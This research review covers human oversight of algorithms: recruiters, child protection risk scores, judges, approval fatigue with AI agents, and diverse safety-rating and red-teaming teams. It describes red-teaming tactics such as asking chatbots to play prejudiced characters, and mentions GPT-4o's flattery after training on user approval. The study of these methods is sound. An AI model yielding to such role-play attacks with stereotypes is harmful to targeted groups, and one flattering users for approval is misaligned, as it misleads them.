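In most laboratory experiments, the overseer works alone on unfamiliar cases, and nobody gets hurt if she is wrong. At work, she may have information about a case that the software lacks, and she can ask a colleague. She may also be behind schedule and reviewing her 200th recommendation of the week. Oversight could therefore work better or worse on the job than in the laboratory.

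Field studies so far have had mixed results. Recruiters made an AI's shortlist more balanced, and child protection workers probably made better decisions with a risk score than without one. In court, a similar score made no measurable difference.

Good field evidence is scarce, partly because the most direct experiment would be unethical. Researchers would have to show decision-makers better scores for some people and worse scores for others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which concerns college admissions, points out that this would knowingly disadvantage the people with worse scores. Most researchers have instead studied records of ordinary work, and a few have randomised whether staff see a score at all.

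### Recruiters and a recommended list

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, finds candidates for employers in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, its recruiters have started each vacancy with a list of 100 people recommended by a model. They can contact people from the list, search the database themselves, or do both. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

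Their fairness ratio is the selection rate for available women divided by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The four-fifths guideline uses a similar ratio.

| Who was selected | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's full list of 100 | 0.642 |
| The model's top candidates, as many as recruiters contacted | 0.699 |
| People recruiters contacted from the model's list | 0.791 |
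| People recruiters contacted by manual search, after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Everyone recruiters contacted when they used both the list and manual search | 0.854 |
| People they found by manual search after looking at the list | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the model had put at the top. On those vacancies, the ratio was 0.710 among the model's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. Because both figures come from the same vacancies, this is the study's best evidence that oversight reduced the imbalance, though it did not remove it.

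Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together are more than the sum of their parts, because the combined process had a higher ratio than manual search. This conclusion is less certain because recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start.

The model's own recommendations suggest that they did. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. For the full lists of 100, the figures are 0.659 and roughly 0.61. Jobindex never retrained the model during the study, so these gaps of 0.03 to 0.05 probably reflect the vacancies. The combined process beat manual search by 0.041, which is about the same amount. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but that is not the difference between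 its own averages.)

Another limitation is that the ratio compares the chosen candidates with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they could do the job. If most qualified electricians are men, a fair list for an electrician's job will have a low ratio. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing people within job categories. In 74 of 87 categories, women were still under-represented among the people contacted. In childcare, where 64 per cent of the CVs were women's, the ratio was 0.73.

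It isn't clear how the recruiters improved on the model. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so a recruiter could not simply look for women to add. In the combined process, the ratio rose from 0.734 among people whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention leads to fairer choices, which is plausible, but they did not vary how much time recruiters had.

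The researchers also could not check whether recruiters chose the right people, because Jobindex does not know who gets hired. It does know how candidates reply, and vacancies with more balanced lists got very slightly more positive replies, so there is no sign that recruiters achieved balance by contacting people who did not want the job.

These recruiters departed from the AI more than the participants in Wilson's hiring experiment did. One possible reason is that the recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could search the whole database for alternatives, while Wilson's participants chose from only five CVs.

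### Child protection teams and a risk score

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county, which avoided the problem of staff choosing when to use the AI. Teams of about five social workers there meet every weekday morning to review new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. They have to decide within minutes which families to investigate, and they choose about 30 per cent.

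For randomly selected households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflected how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1 to 48 per cent for a score of 20. The model drew mainly on the family's history with child protection services, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation. The team heard the allegation before someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. Teams did not have to consult the score or act on it, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of cases.

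The trial covered 4,681 children. The control group had 166 hospital admissions for injury per 1,000 children. When teams had access to the score, there were about 34 fewer per 1,000, a fall of 21 per cent. This narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six components in advance but not the index, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). Together, these results are moderately good evidence that the score helped to protect children.

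The evidence on group disparities is weaker. Girls, Hispanic children, Black children and children from low-income families all had worse scores on the harm index in the control group. With the algorithm, these gaps shrank by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Among children with below-median risk scores, Black children in the control group were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others, and the gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children.

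### Why the workers and the algorithm did better together

Teams investigated about as many families as before, and children with high scores were no more likely to be among them, so more investigations of high-scoring children do not explain the result.

Teams seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Children who scored 20 but whom teams decided not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the algorithm, and about 0.1 above it with the algorithm. Investigators also found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. They did not normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects which children the teams sent them to.

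A high score does not always mean that another visit would help. Suppose a child scores 19 because her family has a long history with the agency, but an investigator visited last month and the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse. Another child scores 2 because his family has no history, but a teacher reports a clear disclosure of sexual abuse. State law requires the agency to investigate the second case, but a team that followed only the scores would visit the first child.

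Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so that they could concentrate on what had changed. There is some support for this in the teams' notes, which were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" when teams had the algorithm. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

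However, the trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the claim that people improved on the algorithm rests on a simulation in which the agency investigates the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers who could see the score did slightly better at preventing harm, though the difference was not statistically significant. The simulated algorithm would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

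### Judges and risk scores

Judges have used risk scores for much longer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that the scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions about bail and sentencing.

In the first randomised trial in a court, which covered 1,891 cases, decisions agreed with the algorithm's recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Providing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the court released people who would reoffend or was needlessly harsh to people who would not. The result was similar across race and gender. The trial is a narrow basis for conclusions about judges in general because an analysis of it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

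A judge can also agree with a system's recommendations in 70 per cent of cases and still be influenced by them very little. If her decisions would have matched the recommendations in 68 per cent of cases without her seeing them, the recommendations changed few of her decisions. Measuring their influence requires a comparison with cases in which she did not see them.

An analysis of data from the same trial found that following the algorithm's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge's unaided decisions and imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The judge was a useful check on the algorithm in this setting, even though the algorithm did not make her more accurate. Testing only whether the recommendations improved her decisions would not have shown this.

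Overrides can also make outcomes less fair. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing algorithm's advice in ways that depended on the defendant's age, employment, marital status and race. The departures gave Black defendants longer sentences, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges' own racial bias may be the cause. Other differences, such as those for young or unemployed defendants, might be reasonable responses to factors the algorithm ignores.

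Field research has found little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people followed bad advice. The field results suggest that an organisation may need to worry as much about staff ignoring a good tool as about staff following a bad one.

In field studies of courts, researchers cannot observe whether someone jailed against the algorithm's advice would have reoffended if released. They can estimate this by comparing strict and lenient judges who are randomly assigned similar cases, but the estimates depend on assumptions about the people whom even lenient judges jail.

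### Approval fatigue

A judge has to decide every case, with or without an algorithm. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have much less to do, because the agent plans and carries out the work and only occasionally asks permission to run a command or delete a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who get many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

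Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseers gradually lose the skills they need, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who lets an agent write all her code gets less practice at writing it, and may then find it harder to spot a subtle mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As machines take over the routine work, people get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens.

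This position paper presents no new data. It draws on decades of research into automation, experiments on people's reliance on AI, interviews with software developers, and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. It also cites, as initial evidence, a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These sources make the argument plausible, but the paper does not describe a direct test, which would follow people supervising agents over several months and measure whether they catch fewer errors at the end.

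If approval fatigue is real, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. One filter sends a reviewer the 100 riskiest actions, including 16 of the harmful ones. She stops 80 per cent of those 16, or about 13. A more cautious filter sends her 500 actions, including all 20 harmful ones. If the extra reviews tire her so much that she stops only 40 per cent of the harmful actions, she will stop eight.

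*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. It treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that the safest policy sends her only some of the agent's actions. The calculation uses real scored data, but the study didn't observe any reviewers, so it can't establish how quickly people tire or what limit is best for a particular job.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers let agents do low-risk work without asking, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. They also recommend that employers rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid rewarding them for the number of approvals they give. Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, although this did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

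They also suggest planting errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would give an employer the known answers that workplaces usually lack. It is also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system.

Poor oversight might also affect how agents behave, because developers often train them on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users showed that training on user approval can go wrong, but nobody has yet shown that reviewer fatigue has this effect.

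### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking. The researchers studied the oversight work itself and did not count the errors the tutors caught.

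The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the oversight work, but they found it repetitive and called it tiring, boring and tedious. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because he saw his job as helping students. The tutors also brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings.

The tutors complained mainly that they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant, so the researchers used the comments only once, in the ninth week, when they revised the assistant's instructions to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. At the same time, they gave the tutors a better interface, with a filter for choosing conversations, a page for discussing them with other tutors, and an inbox for feedback on their comments.

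Tutors liked the filter and the discussion page best. In questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task afterwards. They still doubted that their comments mattered and still did not know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. If tutors disagree about whether a hint gives away too much or too little, a better screen can show the disagreement, but the lecturer has to decide who is right.

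The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of using the new interface, so it is too small and short to establish how common these problems are. But it shows that overseers can lose interest even when the workload is light. Reducing the number of approvals may therefore help with fatigue but leave people just as bored.

### The people around the overseer

Before the discussion page existed, the tutors were already sharing anonymised conversations with one another privately. Isabella Banks would probably see this as part of oversight. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), she argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people at least as much as on the relationship between one person and a machine. She singles out professionals' relationships with their colleagues, with the system's developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

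Banks worries that a confident AI will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Her article is an opinion piece, and these findings do not by themselves show that staff will stop consulting one another.

The child protection trial fits her argument fairly well. Workers discussed each case until they agreed, the agency helped choose what information the model would use, and the model's developers designed the score around needs that workers had expressed. Some disparities also shrank more when larger teams used the score. But the trial did not compare teams with individual decision-makers, and the agency did not assign team sizes at random, so group discussion may not have been what made the score useful.

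The tutors had colleagues but little contact with the students affected. They could message students through the new interface, but students could not reply. Some tutors wanted to discuss with students how the assistant should behave, which might have helped settle what the tutors should look for. More contact would also have reduced students' privacy, since the tutors were reading their conversations.

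### Conditions for effective oversight

The studies suggest that oversight is more likely to work under five conditions. No study randomly varied any of these conditions, so we can only infer each one's effect from what happened where it was present or absent.

| Condition | What the studies show | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Teams who knew the new allegation probably made better choices with a score based on family history | That they did better because the model did not use the allegation |
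| Time | Recruiters' choices were most balanced among the candidates they had examined most closely | That giving recruiters more time would make their choices fairer |
| Authority | Child protection workers and judges could both reject the algorithm's advice, but only the workers' decisions seem to have improved | That either group would have done worse without this freedom |
| Feedback | Tutors who rarely saw the effect of their comments doubted that they mattered | That feedback would help overseers catch more errors |
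| Manageable volume | Tutors could cope with five conversations a week but still found them repetitive | That reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as requests increase |

Access to independent information has the best support as a reason human overseers can improve on an algorithm, but it helps only those who know how to use it. Angelova and colleagues, as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studied 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm and had information it lacked. The judges who did better than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well.

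Authority is part of oversight, but the results from court suggest that it is not enough. Melanie Fink's analysis of the EU's oversight duty, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), also considers whether overseers understand the system and whether their working environment supports them. The Colorado workers had an advantage here because they knew what the score predicted and had trained on examples where following it would be a mistake.

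An employer could test some of these conditions. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to 50 approvals a day and half to 200, and plant ten known errors in each person's work every week, with a safeguard to stop the errors from taking effect. Within each group, it could tell half of the reviewers which errors they had missed. If reviewers with 50 approvals caught eight of the ten errors and those with 200 caught five, the employer would know that the heavier workload led reviewers to miss three more. It would also learn whether feedback made up any of the difference and, after six months, whether the reviewers were getting better or worse.

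## Whether diverse review teams find more bias and risk

A review team gains from an extra member only if she notices things her colleagues miss. People who call for diverse teams, including some regulators and standards bodies, therefore assume that people with different backgrounds miss different things, and that a team will act on what each member reports. Either assumption can be wrong. The kind of background also matters, because evidence that women and men make different mistakes does not show that lawyers and engineers do, or that people who have suffered discrimination notice more of it than others.

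### Three reviewers and 100 hazards

Suppose an AI system has 100 hazards. Any reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of 80 ordinary ones. The other 20 are harder for most people to see. A type A reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of them, and a type B reviewer has a 50 per cent chance. In a hiring tool, the 20 might be obstacles for people who use screen readers, and type B reviewers might be screen-reader users. The reviewers work independently and report only real hazards.

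The probability that three type A reviewers all miss a given ordinary hazard is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so together they find 70 of the 80. For a hard hazard, the probability is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, so they find only about three of the 20.

| Team | Ordinary hazards found | Hard hazards found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three As | 70 | 3 | 73 |
| Two As and a B | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| Two As and a B, with half of B's lone reports dismissed | 65 | 6 | 71 |
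| Four As | 75 | 4 | 79 |
| Three Bs | 70 | 18 | 88 |

A team of three As that replaces one A with a B finds about eight more hazards, a larger gain than it would get by hiring a fourth A. But this advantage depends on the As accepting B's reports. Only B notices about 19 of the mixed team's 81 hazards. If the As dismiss half of these, the mixed team ends up with 71 hazards, two fewer than three As would have found. The two teams break even if the As dismiss about 43 per cent.

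The damage comes from treating B differently. Suppose each team dismissed half of all lone reports, whoever made them. A team of three As would then keep about 56 hazards and the mixed team about 61. Both would do badly, but the mixed team would still be ahead.

The last row of the table shows that three Bs find more hazards than any mixed team, because in this example a B is a better reviewer than an A. A mixed team beats both kinds of uniform team only if each type has its own blind spot. Suppose that 60 hazards are ordinary, 20 are hard for As and 20 are hard for Bs. Three As or three Bs would find 73, and two As and a B would find 79. Anyone who argues for a mixed team rather than a team of people with one particular background needs evidence that each group tends to miss hazards that the other finds.

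### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument that diversity can matter more than skill, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem has a limited number of possible solutions, and everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. Each solver has her own method of looking for improvements. One solver starts from some solution and improves it until she gets stuck, then another continues from there. The team stops when nobody can improve the result.

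The theorem assumes that no single method always reaches the best solution and that, for every solution except the best, at least one available method can find an improvement. Under these and some technical conditions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a large enough team picked from it at random will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best individuals.

For example, suppose 3,000 solvers are split equally among three methods, P, Q and R. P reaches the best solution from 60 per cent of starting points, and Q and R each reach it from 50 per cent. The 20 best individuals all use P, so they all get stuck in the same places and succeed 60 per cent of the time. A random team of 20 has a 99.9 per cent chance of including all three methods. Whenever two of the methods are stuck, the third can make progress, so a team with all three always succeeds. Scott Page made the same point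 in the University of Michigan's announcement of the result, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004). He said that if the best solvers "tend to think about a problem similarly", they may not be very effective as a group.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the original paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and describes them as a misuse of mathematics that could obscure the truth. The example above shows why a critic might think so. The "team of the best" is in effect one method repeated 20 times, and the assumptions guarantee that a team with every method will succeed. Those assumptions leave little to prove, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they hold for a real team.

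Hong and Page also simulated solvers searching among solutions with randomly assigned values. Finding a good solution then gives no clue about where to find a better one, so there is little for an expert to know. When similar solutions have similar values, as they do in many real problems, teams of the best performers tend to do better, although diverse teams can regain the advantage when more methods are available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show if or when it does.

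The theorem is still useful as a list of conditions. It concerns differences in method, which may or may not follow from differences in sex, ethnicity or profession. It also assumes that a solver recognises a better solution as soon as a colleague finds one. For a review team, this would mean that the As accept B's report of a hazard they had missed. In the calculation above, the mixed team lost its advantage when the As did not accept B's report.

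In a later article, *Making the Difference*, Page argues that the benefit in problem solving comes from combining people's tools, which can achieve more together than separately. For example, someone would discover a wrongful rejection by the insurance company's hiring tool only by combining what the applicant and the recruiter knew. A count of what each reviewer notices alone leaves out such discoveries, so it may understate what a team that communicates well can find.

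### Engineers who make different mistakes

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether engineers' demographic background affects the bias they build into software. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details in a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose scores on a standard test the researchers already knew. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants identical except for sex, to see whether the predictions changed.

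The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and another received data without those gaps. The other two groups received the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. Engineers who showed less implicit bias on a test about gender and careers did no better. However, engineers in the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program was therefore more accurate than averaging those of two men's programs.

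The arithmetic behind this is simple. If two programs have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, and neither is biased overall, the average of their predictions has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose each person's errors have a variance (σ²) of 100. Averaging two men's estimates reduces the variance to 90 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while averaging a man's and a woman's reduces it to 70 if the correlation is 0.4. These correlations are invented, but the example shows how an engineer who is no more accurate than her colleagues can still improve their joint result.

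This is good evidence that people from different groups can make different mistakes, which is the first half of the argument for diverse teams. It is weaker evidence that diverse teams reduce bias. Averaging cancels only the errors that the programs do not share, so if both programs score women five points too low, their average does too. The summary of results reports a gain in performance, not a smaller gap between men and women. The teams also existed only on the researchers' computers, so no contribution could be ignored, as it could be in a real team where people have to persuade their colleagues.

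The result for minorities also calls for some caution, because only about 5 per cent of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the others.

VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* contradicts its headline in the text, which reports that individuals were more or less equally biased whatever their race or sex. The experiment gives more support to combining the work of people who make different errors than to hiring less biased individuals from particular groups, which an employer who believed the headline might try to do.

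### The same conversation, rated by different people

Much of the other evidence concerns raters, who judge whether an AI system's output is safe. A rater who calls more outputs unsafe may have noticed a harm that others missed, or may have understood the output just as they did but applied a stricter standard. This is the distinction between sensitivity and criterion drawn earlier for overseers.

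*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two large sets of ratings that let researchers study such differences. For one set, 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of every conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

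In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36 per cent of White raters and 70 per cent of Black raters called this conversation unsafe. They suggest that the history of racist violence made Black raters more alert to the phrase.

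What a team flags depends on its decision rule as well as its members. Suppose a company asks three White raters about this conversation and follows the majority. At the rates above, they would call it unsafe about 30 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a Black rater would raise that to 45 per cent. If the company instead took a second look whenever any rater objected, three White raters would trigger one 74 per cent of the time, and the mixed panel 88 per cent. In this example, changing the rule has a larger effect than changing the panel, but a company that investigates every objection will also investigate more harmless outputs.

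The lynching conversation that Homan and colleagues chose as an illustration isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, they found no clear differences by ethnicity alone or by sex alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while the odds that an East Asian woman would call one unsafe were about half those for a White man. These estimates rest on small groups. The sample had only 24 raters in its "Asian" category, which was separate from the South Asian one. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a team with more women or more ethnic minorities will automatically be stricter.

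The company's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they chose "unsafe" more often than the diverse crowd's majority did. In 30 per cent of cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd's majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been enforcing company rules that ordinary people thought too strict. Whether the experts found more harm or only more rule violations depends on whose definition of harm is right.

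### How much a rater's background predicts

Demographic background only weakly predicts how strict a rater will be. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. On average, age, sex and, where available, ethnicity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how readily raters called things harmful. A rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries with similar values in a worldwide survey, also accounted for about 5 per cent. Adding cultural zone to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets.

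Other studies have found similar results. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 7 per cent when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Much of the variation came from the prompts, so raters' traits could not have explained most of it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the demographic signal in the DICES ratings as weak but finds a much stronger one, especially for age, in ratings of doctor-patient conversations.

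Experience may be a better guide, though it is harder to recruit for. PluriHarms raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that raters' attitudes to each post predicted their toxicity ratings more consistently than demographics did. One of those attitudes was whether the post should be removed, which makes the finding less informative, because people who want a post removed will usually also call it toxic.

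The wording of the question also matters. According to *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rating AI-generated images agreed less about whether an image would harm them than about whether it would harm others, and the gap between the two ratings varied by demographic group. A company that asks only "Is this harmful?" will not know whether each rater was judging harm to themselves or to others.

Diversity could still matter despite these small percentages. The 5 per cent figures measure how strict people are in general, while the team calculation depends on which hazards each person misses. Suppose one group objects to insults against religion and another objects equally often to sexual content. The statistical model would find no difference between the groups because they are equally strict on average, but a team with members from both would catch far more than a team from only one.

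Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for individual items that only one cultural group considered unsafe. They sorted countries into four groups by how traditional or secular their values were and how much people valued self-expression over economic and physical security. An item counted as culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one group probably considered it unsafe. Around 10 per cent of items met this test in most of the datasets, and about 3 per cent met a stricter version. For example, all five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values considered one comment attacking the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expressive values did.

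Chance could account for a good part of the 10 per cent. Suppose two groups have identical views, with one person in five in each group considering an item unsafe, and five people from each group rate it. The paper's main rule would classify that item as culturally sensitive about 9 per cent of the time by chance alone. If half of each group considered the item unsafe, the figure would be 30 per cent. Many items in these datasets had more raters, which reduces the problem, and Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate. The stricter 3 per cent is probably a safer figure to plan with. Even at that rate, a developer who screens a million outputs would have 30,000 that a team from the wrong part of the world might approve.

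### Attacks by members of the targeted group

Red teaming comes closer to testing discovery, because red teamers have to produce the harmful output themselves. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran an exercise at Google in which 225 people attacked a chatbot. Each attacker's instructions specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Other participants then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. The exercise produced 8,360 conversations. All participants lived in the United States.

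| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Hate-speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference in judging hate speech was statistically significant. Members of the targeted group were more likely to see a violation in an existing conversation, but there is no good evidence that they were better at provoking violations.

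The reasons people gave for their judgements suggest that members of the targeted group and outsiders both have blind spots. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, generalisations that sound like compliments. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something bigoted and the chatbot failed to challenge it. A mixed team does better than either uniform one when blind spots differ in this way. However, this evidence comes from reading a sample of comments, and Weidinger and colleagues did not count how many violations each group would have missed.

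The attack results test discovery less well than they appear to, because the instructions told outsiders both the targeted group and the rule. In the opening calculation, B was valuable for noticing hazards that nobody had told the As to look for. An employer that gives every red teamer a detailed assignment removes much of that advantage. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how far good instructions can replace experience than of the limits of experience.

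Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave red teamers more freedom in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans often stereotype them as less able, and the word for their universities, *jibangdae*, is an insult. In 45-minute sessions, participants tried to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to insult people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

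An ordinary demographic form would not record this diversity of experience, because these participants could have the same age, sex and ethnicity as graduates of the most prestigious university in Seoul. Many of them based their attacks on their own experiences. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from top universities. He asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then calls a friend to talk about him. The chatbot had the parent say that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, though the prompt had mentioned neither.

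The study had no outsiders, so it can't show that they would have found less, though an outsider might not have thought of that phone call. Participants also judged their own success and could use ready-made templates. Most red teamers would know the most popular technique, which was asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character.

The psychological harm is clearer. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, by 1.08 standard deviations, and their negative feelings rose almost as much. They became more conscious of being stigmatised, and their regard for their own group fell, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some came to believe that the chatbot's responses reflected what society secretly thought of them.

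This happened even though the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had someone watch for distress, and offered a guided meditation afterwards. A company that takes fewer precautions might do more harm. However, 14 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, and many were proud of protecting others like them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own identity from that of reading any kind of abuse, and nobody checked how long the distress lasted.

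In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a proposal for a research workshop, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out that non-disclosure agreements often hide how companies select red teamers and how the work affects them. The Google and Korean exercises suggest a division of labour that might reduce the burden on red teamers. People who have experienced a stereotype could describe the situations in which it appears, and others could carry out most of the attacks. Members of the stereotyped group would still judge some of the results, because the Google exercise found a difference at that stage, but they would not have to spend hours trying to make a model produce insults about them. Neither study tested this arrangement.

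### What happens when a team has to agree

Nearly all of these studies collected each person's work separately. Members of real review teams also talk to each other, and someone who notices something unusual has to convince the others. Research on ordinary work teams includes those conversations. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined 2,638 results from 615 earlier reports in a 2024 registered report, a study whose methods a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. On average, teams with more demographic, job-related or cognitive diversity performed slightly better, but the correlations were all below 0.1.

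With a correlation of 0.1, a team that is more diverse than average has about a 53 per cent chance of performing better than average. The correlation was somewhat stronger for complex and creative work, which may well include looking for hazards. Still, most of the underlying studies measured how well teams did their normal jobs, from selling to product design. They give good reason to doubt that diversity brings large benefits everywhere, but don't show whether it helps with the narrower task of noticing what others miss.

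A small average gain could also result from large gains in some teams and losses in others. In the calculation with three reviewers, a team that added a B found eight more hazards when colleagues listened to her, but one or two fewer when they dismissed half of what she alone reported. If mixed teams were split evenly between these two kinds, the average gain would be only about three.

Critics of diversity policies often use the word tokenism for adding one person from a group to make a team look representative and then giving her little influence. The DICES ratings show another problem with relying on one person. Seventy per cent of Black raters considered the lynching conversation unsafe, and the other 30 per cent considered it safe or were unsure. A company that appointed a single Black reviewer and treated her view as that of Black people in general would therefore have had roughly a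 three in ten chance of hearing no objection. With two Black reviewers, that chance would fall to about one in ten.

Diverse teams may also take longer to agree, and sometimes the extra time is wasted. In the Google exercise, some people disagreed because they had interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story could "promote" a stereotype. A more diverse team cannot resolve an ambiguous rule, but its disagreements may show that the rule needs rewriting.

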